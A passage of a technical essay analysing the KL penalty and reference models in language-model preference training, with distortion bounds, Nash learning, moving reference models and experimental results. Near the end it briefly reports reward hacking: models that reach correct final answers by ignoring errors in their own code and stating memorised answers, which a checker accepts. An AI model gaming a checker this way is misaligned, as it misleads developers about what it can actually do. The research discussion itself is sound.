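An agent's influence is its long-run share of the attention in the network, so it is high when other influential agents observe the agent's model. The division by β comes from the log-odds formula, in which each round adds reward/β to the logarithm of each answer's probability. The other agents then average those logarithms. An agent can double its weight by halving its β or doubling all its rewards. The starting models affect the final answer only if there is a tie.

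Vojnović illustrated the rule with three copies of a small language model, each trained to favour a different quality that people had rated in pairs of answers. In one version, the central model had a quarter of the influence, but its β was a quarter of the others', which gave it the largest weight. In the other version, all three had the same β and the central model had 70% of the influence. After 25 rounds, the pooled policy favoured the answer the formula predicted on 94% and 93%, respectively, of the prompts where weighting the models made a difference. The test measured which of two existing answers the models preferred, not what they would write themselves.

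If one agent is a frozen checkpoint that the others can observe, directly or through each other, the others no longer converge on a single answer, and their final policies depend permanently on the checkpoint. In Vojnović's example, two agents each put 20% of their attention on a frozen model and 80% on themselves. Their reward favours one answer by 1, while the checkpoint favours another by 6 in log-odds. The agents' reward lead is multiplied by 1/0.2 = 5, so the checkpoint's answer stays ahead by 1. Each agent ends up giving that answer 71% of the time and its own preferred answer 26%.

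Ordinary fine-tuning from the checkpoint at β = 0.2 would produce the same policy. Like the frozen agent, a standard reference model affects everyone who trains from it but is unaffected by what they learn.

### Is matching people's shares the right aim?

Xiao and colleagues want a policy to match the share of people who prefer each answer, but only on prompts that have no single correct answer. On a factual question, if 30% of people prefer an answer that repeats a popular misconception, a policy that matched these shares would repeat the misconception 30% of the time.

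Opinion pooling was developed largely for factual questions. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) introduces it with the examples of a jury that must decide the facts of a case and a panel of climate experts that must report to a government. On such questions, a source can deserve more weight because it is reliable, but reliability is hard to quantify. When de Carvalho and colleagues used three methods to weight the same four experts, one method put all the weight on a single expert and another gave each about a quarter. The pooled results were still similar because the experts mostly agreed. The choice of weights matters much more when a reference model and the people surveyed disagree sharply.

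On factual questions, a developer could in principle give the reference model more weight on subjects where it is usually right, though not with a single β. On matters of taste, the reference model could be reliable only as a guide to what people want, which a large survey already measures more directly.

Even on matters of taste, a 70% share for coffee could mean that 70% of people always choose it or that everyone chooses it seven times out of ten. A reward model with one score per answer can't distinguish these cases. If 70% of people always want coffee, a policy that matches the shares gives a random person the drink they prefer 58% of the time, while a policy that always recommends coffee does so 70% of the time. Which policy is fairer depends on how one thinks conflicting preferences should be combined.

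Matching also reflects the split in people's preferences only across many conversations, while most users see only one answer. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the choice depends on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that recommended the vegan dish in 90% of conversations would reproduce the first split, but the chain would learn more from a single answer that stated the percentages. Matching is more useful when someone looks at many answers together, as in a simulated survey.

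These objections to 70% as a target for the coffee answer don't support the 37% that the penalty produces at β = 1. A developer who has surveyed enough people to know that 70% prefer coffee learns nothing more about their tastes from a reference model that recommends coffee 20% of the time.

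## Does the penalty make the aggregation of conflicting preferences worse?

A vote between coffee and tea counts how many people prefer each drink, but not how strongly. Suppose that 70% of people value coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.5, while the other 30% value coffee at 0 and tea at 0.5. Coffee wins the vote, but its average utility is 0.42, compared with 0.50 for tea.

Average utility is a different standard from preference matching, and a fairly modest one, since it ignores how utility is spread between people. But it allows a clean test of the penalty. Training uses only comparisons, so it may miss the policy with the highest average utility, and the test is whether anchoring to the reference model increases the shortfall. Gölz and colleagues measure the shortfall by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion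 of 2 means that the method can end up with half the best achievable average utility.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the gap between two answers' scores is s times the gap between their utilities for that person, where s is choice sharpness (β in their paper). At s = 4.6, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

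Inconsistent choices are useful because they carry some information about how much people care. At s = 4.6, the people who slightly prefer coffee pick it only 61% of the time, while the others pick tea 91% of the time. Coffee therefore wins 46% of comparisons, and a developer who followed the comparisons would correctly choose tea. If everyone chose with perfect consistency, coffee would win 70% of comparisons.

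### What comparisons can't reveal

The information is incomplete because large differences in utility produce similar choice probabilities. At s = 4.6, doubling a utility gap from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of picking the better answer only from 91% to 99%.

Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a population on which any method can fail. About 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The shares are chosen so that every pair of answers splits the population evenly. The special answer has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but if each person makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses whichever answer is special. When there are many answers, every method therefore has some case in which it almost never picks the special one.

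Replacing 0.1 with ever smaller values, and adjusting the shares, brings the ratio up to

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

This is 2.34 at s = 4.6 and close to s/2 when s is large. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person, even with infinitely many people.

Asking each person for several comparisons could help, since a method might then detect that the same people keep choosing the special answer. With enough comparisons from everyone, a developer could estimate each person's utilities up to a constant and find the best average exactly. But the usual methods pool all the comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same difficulty for types of user. Under some conditions the best single policy maximises the average reward over types, but finding it may require labels for the type of user who made each comparison,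 which developers often don't have.

### What a single reward measures

Reward-based training gives each answer one score. If people have different utilities, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all of their choices, so the reward model can only approximate them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the approximation follows the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

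An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins, on average, against an answer drawn at random from those that developers put up for comparison. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score. When the fit is as good as possible, nudging the score of an answer y up or down gains nothing, which requires

average predicted win rate of y = average actual win rate of y

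The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side rises with y's reward, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher reward. Under the KL penalty, the answers with the highest Borda scores therefore have their probabilities raised by the largest factor relative to the reference model.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count tends to rank broadly acceptable answers above those that some people love and others hate. That can be a sensible way to settle a disagreement, but it isn't the same as maximising average utility.

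Without a KL limit, training always selects the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is at least about s for large s, and at most the square of the unavoidable minimum, or roughly s²/4. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper bound to twice the minimum, which is 4.69 at s = 4.6. Their proof weights every pair of answers equally, but the bound doesn't depend on the number of answers, so adding duplicates extends it to unequal weights. Reward-based training without a penalty therefore causes more distortion than necessary, but not disastrously more.

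### How a KL limit can make it worse

A KL limit can turn a harmless error in the reward model into a serious one. In a simplified version of the example in Gölz and colleagues' proof, a prompt has three possible answers, and 96% of people share one set of utilities while the other 4% share another. At s = 4.6, the answers compare as follows.

| Answer | Worth to the 96% | Worth to the 4% | Average utility | Wins against the best answer |
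|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |
| Fair | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

The fair answer is far better than the niche one on average, and 69% of people pick it when they compare the two directly. Both lose so heavily to the best answer that the majority's choices barely distinguish them, but the niche answer does slightly better because the 4% nearly always pick it. If the best answer makes up 99% of the answers drawn for comparison, the fair and niche answers are very rarely compared directly, and the niche answer gets the higher Borda score and reward.

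Without a KL limit this doesn't matter, since the best answer has by far the highest reward and the policy always gives it. But suppose the reference model gives the fair and niche answers half the time each and the best answer almost never. A KL limit of log 2, or 0.69 nats, is just enough to let the policy always give one of the two common answers. Training makes it give the niche answer, which has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the fair one.

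The reference model's average utility was 0.12, so people would have been better off, on average, if the developer had not trained the model. The best policy is still guaranteed to score at least as high as the reference model, but only on the reward.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of both reward-based training under a KL limit and DPO can grow exponentially with s. As s rises, the majority's choices against the best answer give less information about how good the other two are, so a smaller minority can put the niche answer ahead. At s = 10, two people in 10,000 are enough to put it ahead of a fair answer that is worth 0.1 to everybody else, even though the fair answer has 500 times the average utility. This is a worst case with extremely reliable choosers, who would pick a worthless answer over an ideal one only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

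### The loss that distortion leaves out

Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within the same KL budget. This puts the methods on equal terms, but it also means that the distortion excludes any utility lost because of the budget itself. With a budget of zero, every method returns the reference model and has a perfect distortion of 1, however bad the reference model is.

The next table gives average utilities for the three-answer example with a budget of 0.69 nats. The reference model splits its remaining probability evenly between the fair and niche answers.

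| Reference probability of the best answer | Reference model | Reward-based training | Best policy within the budget | Best policy without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Practically zero | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.96 |

In the first row, no policy within the budget can give the best answer more than about 16.5% of the time. Ranking the other two answers wrongly loses only about 7% of the utility achievable within the budget, a distortion ratio of 1.08. The budget itself removes 72% of the utility achievable without it, but the distortion ratio does not include this loss.

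The wrong ranking does more damage in the other two rows, but those apply only when the reference model almost never gives the best answer in any wording. Such cases are probably uncommon, so on most prompts a tight budget is likely to do more harm by keeping good answers rare than by exposing errors in the ranking.

A budget of 0.69 nats is also tighter than the budgets in many training runs. In the first row, it corresponds to a β of about 0.57. At β = 0.05, with the same rewards, the policy would give the best answer more than 99.9% of the time in both of the first two rows.

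### Comparing answers without scoring them

The wrong ranking comes from reducing people's choices to one score per answer, a step that a method can avoid. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model to estimate the chance that a random person prefers one answer to another. They then look for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. (The method is separate from Nash's bargaining solution.) Voting theorists call the corresponding rule maximal lotteries, because the winner can be a lottery over several answers.

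Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three types of people. Each type has a firm view about one pair of answers and is indifferent about the rest. Together their preferences form a cycle in which the second answer beats the first, the first beats the third, and the third beats the second. If one type makes up 32.3% of people and the other two 33.8% each, reward-based training without a penalty always gives the same answer, while Nash learning gives the three answers 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% of the time. A tiny shift in the population can switch reward-based training to a different answer but changes the Nash policy only slightly.

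Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion possible, about s/2, for every reference model and every KL budget. The proof is short. Let c be the amount by which a person's chance of picking an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 exceeds one half, which is 0.49 at s = 4.6. A person's chance of picking x over y rises by at most s/4 for each unit by which x is better, and falls by at least c for each unit by which x is worse. Averaging over people gives

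share who pick x over y ≤ 1/2 + (s/4) × average utility of x − c × average utility of y

Now let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility within the budget. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the budget, so the left-hand side is at least 1/2. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most s/(4c) times the Nash policy's, or 2.34 times at s = 4.6.

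In the three-answer example, when the best answer is practically out of reach, the Nash policy gives the fair answer, because 69% of people prefer it to the niche one. The argument also works for other limits on distance from the reference model, such as the chi-squared divergence. With a penalty instead of a budget, the guarantee holds against every policy that is no further from the reference model than the Nash policy is.

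The guarantee has the same limitations as distortion in general. Nash learning performs well within the budget, but it can't recover the 72% that the budget rules out. It also doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier example where 70% of people value only X and 30% value only Y, the Nash policy without a limit always gives X. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it. It asks whether a policy with access to a user's settings and stored memory could achieve the same guarantee for many overlapping groups at once.

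### Which answers people compare

The three-answer example depends on the best answer appearing in most of the comparisons even though the reference model hardly ever gives it. This could happen if the compared answers came from a different model. If they came from the reference model, nearly all the comparisons would involve only the fair and niche answers, and the reward model would rank those two correctly.

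Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of reward-based training can be when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. They know only that it can be at least about s. An answer would be useful because many developers sample comparisons from the reference model or something close to it.

Near-duplicates can produce the same imbalance. In their full proof, Gölz and colleagues draw all answers equally often but include many copies of the best one. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models naturally produce such copies, because the same advice can be worded in many ways. The reward then depends partly on how many paraphrases of each answer happen to be sampled.

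Some developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, which would help in the example even though it discards information. Halpern and colleagues say that this ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is the Copeland rule. The fair answer beats the niche one, so it would rank higher. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper limit on distortion for the Copeland rule as for the Borda count, but their result doesn't cover training with a KL limit.

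The distortion gets much worse when the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. Gölz and colleagues construct a sequence of answers for three equally large groups. The first answer is worth one third to everybody. The second is worth nothing to one group and 0.49 to the other two. At s = 4.6, the second answer wins 50.7% of comparisons with the first, although its average utility is slightly lower. Each later answer is worth nothing to the group that had the most under the previous answer, and just enough to the other two groups to win a narrow majority. Average utility falls towards zero along the sequence. If almost all comparisons are between neighbouring answers, the reward model gives the last answer the highest score, and the distortion has no upper limit.

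The penalty doesn't cause this failure, since the proof uses a budget large enough to allow every policy. Staying close to the reference model would limit the damage. The pattern may be less artificial than it looks, because a developer who trains in rounds and compares each new version mainly with the previous one would collect comparisons between neighbours.

### How far one label can move the policy

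Anchoring also limits the influence of any single comparison, a benefit that average utility doesn't capture. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit from differential privacy, a standard that requires a program's output to be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data.

Suppose changing one label can change the reward of any answer by at most Δ. In the formula for the tilted policy, each exp(reward/β) then changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β), and so does the sum that normalises them. The probability of any answer therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/β), whatever the reference model. If Δ is 0.001, the relative change is at most about 0.2% at β = 1 and 4% at β = 0.05.

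How small Δ is depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues work it out for reward models that add up weighted features of an answer. With 100,000 comparisons that cover 1,000 features evenly, and rewards between −1 and 1, their formula implies that one label can change an answer's probability by at most 18% at β = 1. At β = 0.05 it allows a change by a factor of 29, which is hardly any protection. The limit is also weaker when few comparisons cover some kinds of answer, because a single label may then be most of the evidence about them.

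The protection applies to one label and one sampled answer. An annotator who supplies a hundred labels has a hundred times the allowance in the exponent, and someone who samples the model repeatedly can learn more about the labels each time. When β is large, the protection defends against a careless or malicious annotator, but it restrains an annotator with unusual and correct information just as much. It also doesn't protect against groups, so it wouldn't stop the 4% in the three-answer example from putting the niche answer ahead.

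### When would a weaker penalty help?

More comparisons won't remove these problems, since the results on distortion already assume an unlimited number. Those results give developers a reason to lower β, but *Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that the policy then ends up giving a single answer. This isn't a defect if the goal is average utility, because some single answer to a prompt is always at least as good on average as any mixture. Someone who also values variety has to weigh it against average utility when choosing β.

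Whether loosening the penalty raises average utility depends mainly on how good the answer with the highest reward is. In the three-answer example, that answer is the best one and the reference model rarely gives it, so a weaker penalty helps a lot. In the sequence of neighbours, the answer with the highest reward is the worst one, and a weaker penalty lets the policy reach it. Nash learning is safer when developers can't tell which case they are in, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how often people compared each pair, as long as they compared every pair often enough to estimate which answer wins. But if the reference model almost never gives the answer people would value most, a tight KL limit will keep that answer rare under Nash learning too.

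## What happens when the reference model is changed, updated or dropped?

Besides lowering β, a developer who thinks the reference model is keeping good answers rare can anchor the policy to a different model, replace the reference model with newer copies of the policy during training, or train without the penalty. Each of these alternatives gives someone or something other than the original reference model more influence over the finished model.

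### Anchoring to a different model

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) used DPO to train two supervised fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters each, one built on Mistral 7B and the other on Llama 2. They trained both on 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They then tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, after a correction for length.

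The first experiments used the usual reference model, the model's own starting checkpoint. The Mistral-based model scored 7.6 before training, 14.0 after training at β = 0.1, and 16.3 at β = 0.01, but only 12.4 at β = 0.005. The Llama-based model did best at β = 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005.

The reference model's odds often outweighed what the policy had learned in training. At β = 0.1, the reward implied by DPO's formula ranked 72% of new pairs correctly for the Mistral-based model, but the policy gave the better answer the higher probability in only 49.5% of them. At β = 0.01, that share rose to 60.5%. Differences in answer length may explain part of the gap.

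Liu and colleagues then kept the same starting models but swapped in stronger reference models. The table gives the best score for each combination.

| Starting model | Before training | Own checkpoint as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama-based | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each model did best with a reference model from its own family, and the best β for those pairings was 1.0, up to a hundred times the earlier values. The Llama-based model ended up worse than before training when the reference was Mistral 7B Instruct, a stronger model from the other family, and at β = 0.1 or less it produced degenerate text. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference model has to resemble the model in training, although four pairings are too few to establish that.

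The Mistral-based model still scored 18.7 at β = 10, higher than it ever did with its own checkpoint as the reference. At that strength, DPO keeps the policy's odds close to the reference model's. If 88% of choices favour one answer, its log-odds over the other should end up only 0.2 above the reference model's. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from copying Mistral 7B Instruct, which scored 20.6. The preferences its developers had trained into it entered the new model through the penalty, alongside GPT-4's preferences from the comparisons.

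A reference model can also be too narrow. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger model's output, and the small model tends to lose the larger one's rarer outputs. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, compared training the small model on preferences after distillation with training the larger model on preferences before distilling it.

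In the toy problem, the true distribution had eight clusters. The larger model could represent six and the distilled one three or four, and the reward was higher for points near one cluster. Over 20 runs per setting, training the larger model first gave higher rewards and more consistent results, and training longer in the other order didn't make up the difference. Training the larger model first also did better in three runs with small language models, of 360 million and 135 million parameters.

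These experiments don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Each policy started as a copy of its reference model, so the policy with the broader reference model also had a broader starting point and a larger network. The language-model test also provides little evidence about rare behaviour, because its reward favoured text that was already likely under the larger model.

Cha and Cho argue that DPO gives almost no training signal for a preferred answer that the reference model rarely gives. That isn't true at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical and DPO's formula gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The signal fades once the policy has raised the answer's odds far enough above the reference model's, even if the answer is still rare. At β = 1, the signal falls to a tenth of its initial strength when the odds have risen about 19-fold, which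 would take an answer from one in a million to 19 in a million. At β = 0.1, the signal would stay strong until the answer was very common.

### Several reference models at once

A developer who doesn't want to depend on one model's tendencies can penalise divergence from several. The developer gives each reference model a weight, with the weights summing to one, and subtracts β times the weighted average of the divergences from the reward. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution, which is the usual tilted policy with the weighted geometric mean of the reference models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, as its reference model. The geometric mean appears because each divergence contains the logarithm of a reference probability, and a weighted average of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean.

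In the running example at β = 1, the policy gives C 21% of the time with the original reference model and 78% of the time with the alternative that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. With the two reference models weighted equally, it gives C 51% of the time.

The geometric mean is again the logarithmic opinion pool, so if any reference model assigns an answer zero probability, the policy can never give that answer. Forward KL penalties replace the geometric mean with an ordinary average, so an answer stays available if any reference model assigns it nonzero probability.

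*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used an approximation for DPO that combines the reference models by a harmonic mean. That mean is even more sensitive to the lowest probability, and in the example it brings C down to 39%. The method gives more weight to whichever reference model's probabilities differ more between the two answers in a pair, whichever answer it favours. A reference model that strongly favours the wrong answer therefore gains influence, and the method relies on such mistakes being small. To keep training stable, Le and colleagues also limit how far the other models' log-probabilities can differ from those of the starting model, which therefore keeps a privileged position.

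On three small sets of comparisons, Le and colleagues' method identified the preferred answer in new pairs more often than DPO did, by between 0.3 and 6.5 percentage points. But their method measured each answer's reward against the combined reference model, while DPO used a single one, so the accuracy figures don't show that the trained models wrote better answers. Le and colleagues do report evidence of better answers on standard language benchmarks, with an average gain of 1.2% over DPO.

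Using several reference models spreads influence among the companies that made them. It doesn't necessarily add points of view, because models trained on similar text, or on one another's answers, may share leanings. The developer still chooses the models and decides how to weight them.

### A reference model that moves

Developers can instead train in rounds, using the policy from each round as the reference model for the next. If every round reaches its optimum and the rewards stay the same, each one multiplies every answer's probability by exp(reward/β) again. After k rounds, the policy is

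ref(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to one

where ref is the original reference model. This is the policy that one round would give with β divided by k. In the running example at β = 1, C's probability is 21% after the first round, 52% after the second and over 99.9% after the tenth. The second policy is only 0.28 nats from its own reference model but 1.11 nats from the original one. With a fixed reference model, C would stay at 21% however long training went on.

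A fixed reference model limits how far the policy can move in total, while one that is repeatedly updated to match the policy limits only the size of each step. With repeated updates, the original model's odds remain in the formula, but any difference in reward between two answers eventually outweighs them. If the rewards are equal, the original odds still determine the answers' relative probability.

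The same idea is older than language models. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) traces it to dynamic policy programming, a method that penalises an agent for moving away from its own previous policy. The agent still ends up with the solution to the original, unpenalised problem, so the penalty does not determine what the final answer should be. It makes computing that answer more reliable, because with gradual steps the guarantee on the result depends on the average of the errors made along the way instead of the largest error, as in the usual guarantee.

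Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, directly compared fixed and moving reference models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve mathematics problems using a code interpreter. In each of three rounds, they sampled solutions, checked the final answers, and ran a version of DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. They tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set.

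| Reference model | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before these rounds) | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Updated each round | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Updated each round | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Updated each round | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

Updating the reference model helped considerably, but β still mattered. At β = 0.01, the model improved fastest in the first round but less in later ones. Xiong and colleagues think its solutions lost variety too quickly, which left fewer useful ones to learn from. They also expect updating the reference model to suit mathematics better than general chat, because checking a final answer gives a more accurate reward than a model of people's preferences.

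Long runs of reinforcement learning use a similar technique. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) finds that the penalty increasingly dominates the training objective, so the policy changes less and less. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's state. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) uses the same resets. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), standard training of this kind stalls after a few hundred steps without these resets.

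By the formula, resetting the reference model k times should be equivalent to keeping it fixed and lowering β on a schedule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this by dividing β by the current round number, so that both methods had the same optimal policy in every round. The schedule did better than a fixed β, but resets did better still, so methods with the same optimal policy can give different results in practice. The suggested reason is that resets keep the policy near the answers found in the previous round, where the reward model was reliable, while a weaker penalty around the original model lets it move elsewhere.

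Updating the reference model gives more influence to the reward, including its mistakes, and less to the people whose writing shaped the original model. If a reward model overrates an answer by one point, ten rounds with the same reward model apply that error ten times. Collecting new comparisons in each round, as Gao and colleagues suggested, gives people a chance to correct the error.

### Training without a reference model

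Some methods for learning from comparisons have no reference model. The simplest drops the reference probabilities from DPO's formula, so the policy has to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one. Liu and colleagues prove that this amounts to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, much like Xiao and colleagues' alternative to the KL penalty. When they trained the Mistral-based model this way, it scored 12.8 and its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 16.3 and 359 tokens for DPO.

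Practical methods that drop the reference model add another restraint in its place. ORPO adds a term that trains the policy to imitate the preferred answers. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, so that the policy can't be rewarded or penalised merely for writing more. These restraints also influence how the policy behaves. ORPO, for example, keeps it close to the writing of whichever people or models produced the preferred answers.

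It is hard to say which approach works best, because the comparison depends on how carefully researchers choose β. Zephyr, a well-known model trained by DPO at β = 0.1, scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2, while Liu and colleagues got 16.3 from DPO at β = 0.01. ORPO fell between them, scoring 14.7 in a comparable setting.

The penalty still seems to be standard in reinforcement learning when the reward comes from people's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, describes it as a typical part of RLHF, meant to guard against errors in the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* says that most papers include it. Neither source counts how many recent models used it, though.

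The main argument for caution is weaker when a program can check the answers, because a checker for arithmetic, for example, makes few mistakes for a policy to exploit. DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models, sets β to zero. Supporters of dropping the penalty argue that a model learning to reason at length naturally moves far from where it started. *Scaling Up RL* instead keeps the penalty, for stability and because it helps the policy keep trying varied solutions. It also notes that rewards in such training can be spurious. A program that checks only the final answer will accept a wrong argument that happens to reach it, and Xiong and colleagues found models reaching correct answers this way, sometimes by ignoring an error in their own code and stating a memorised answer.

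Some benefits of a penalty don't depend on the reference model having learned anything. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained networks from scratch with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and rewarded them only at the end of each attempt. Without a penalty, their error rate rose as training continued. A penalty with β = 0.04 prevented this, even though the reference model was just a recent snapshot of the same network. This is good evidence that limiting each step can stabilise training, but it doesn't support deferring to an earlier model's values.

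### When the starting model is capable and when it is weak

Whether a fixed reference model helps on checkable tasks depends heavily on how often that model is already right. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. At β = 0.3, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/0.3), or about 28. The best policy is therefore right 97% of the time if the reference model is right half the time, but less than 3% of the time if the reference model is right once in a thousand attempts.

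*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, from October 2026, shows both sides of this with a half-billion-parameter model. In PantryPlan, the model picks ingredients for a snack that meets several nutritional targets, and more than one snack qualifies. In MathIR, it solves algebra problems in a sequence of steps. The diversity score is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions.

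| Task | β | Diversity | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0 | 0.00 | 53% |
| PantryPlan | 0.3 | 0.93 | 83% |
| MathIR | 0 | 0.00 | 46% |
| MathIR | 0.3 | 0.10 | 21% |

On PantryPlan, the starting model already produced varied answers, and the penalty preserved that variety while raising the success rate. On MathIR, the same penalty added a little variety but cut the success rate by more than half. Both differences in success rate are large, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the success rates without a penalty come from only two training runs per task.

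Averaged over the three tasks where the researchers could measure the starting model's diversity, a penalty strong enough to match the diversity of their replay method reduced correctness somewhat. A penalty can preserve only the variety in the reference model, while replay is limited to solutions that turn up during training.

Dropping the penalty isn't always safe, even when the reward is accurate. In the same study, a single run trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MathIR without a penalty or replay. The model's success rate within eight attempts rose from 23% to 37%, then collapsed, and at the end none of its 4,096 sampled answers was correct. With replay, the model reached 74%. The checker was reliable throughout, so the failure came from the training process rather than a mistaken reward.

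### What still holds the policy near its start

A policy trained without a penalty usually begins as a copy of the model that would have been its reference, and training changes it in small steps. Consider an idealised run in which each step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(step size × reward) and rescales. After n steps, the result is the tilted policy with

β = 1 / (n × step size)

In the running example, a hundred steps of size 0.01 give exactly the policy that a penalty of β = 1 would give. Another hundred steps give the β = 0.5 policy. Real training adjusts a network's weights, so it doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the formula helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. A developer who sets β to zero and stops after a fixed number of steps still lets the starting model influence the result, without choosing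 how much.

Step size matters even when there is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their DPO runs, Xiong and colleagues found that a learning rate of 1e-6 destroyed the model's reasoning after a few steps. Rates of 2e-7 to 4e-7 worked when combined with solutions sampled from the current model. They suggest that the smaller steps helped by keeping the model from moving too far.

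Sampling also limits reinforcement learning, which can reward only answers that the policy gives. Answer D, which starts with a probability of one in a million, has the highest reward and so would be the best choice at β = 0. In the October 2026 study, the main runs drew 16 answers to each prompt on each of eight passes, or 128 per prompt. If D's probability stayed at one in a million, such a run would have about a 1 in 7,800 chance of sampling it. Training on other prompts could make D more likely. Otherwise, someone would have to add it to the training data.

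On-policy sampling also helps explain why reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing much of what it does. Each update makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less likely, whereas imitation can train it on text it would almost never write. In a related result, Xiong and colleagues found that training raised the share of problems their models solved in a few attempts, but that with more than 16 attempts, the trained models did about as well as the original models. They conclude that training mostly brought out knowledge the models already had.

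This implicit closeness limits the policy's movement more reliably than it preserves the starting model's abilities. Even a solution that starts out common can disappear if another becomes more likely early in training. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* reports that a model trained without a penalty or replay solved 55% of OlympiadBench competition problems within 32 attempts, down from 63% before training. A KL penalty would have pulled the policy back towards solutions that were becoming rare, although a small β does so only weakly. Without the penalty, a solution that has become rare gets almost no further training signal.

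When developers drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model by setting β to zero, they lose a way to control its influence with one number. The starting model still influences the policy, by an amount that depends on its weights, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the number of samples per prompt. It can also shape the reward if the reward model was built from it. Developers can keep a frozen copy of the starting model and measure how far the policy has moved from it, but they can't use that distance to identify good answers that were never sampled during training.
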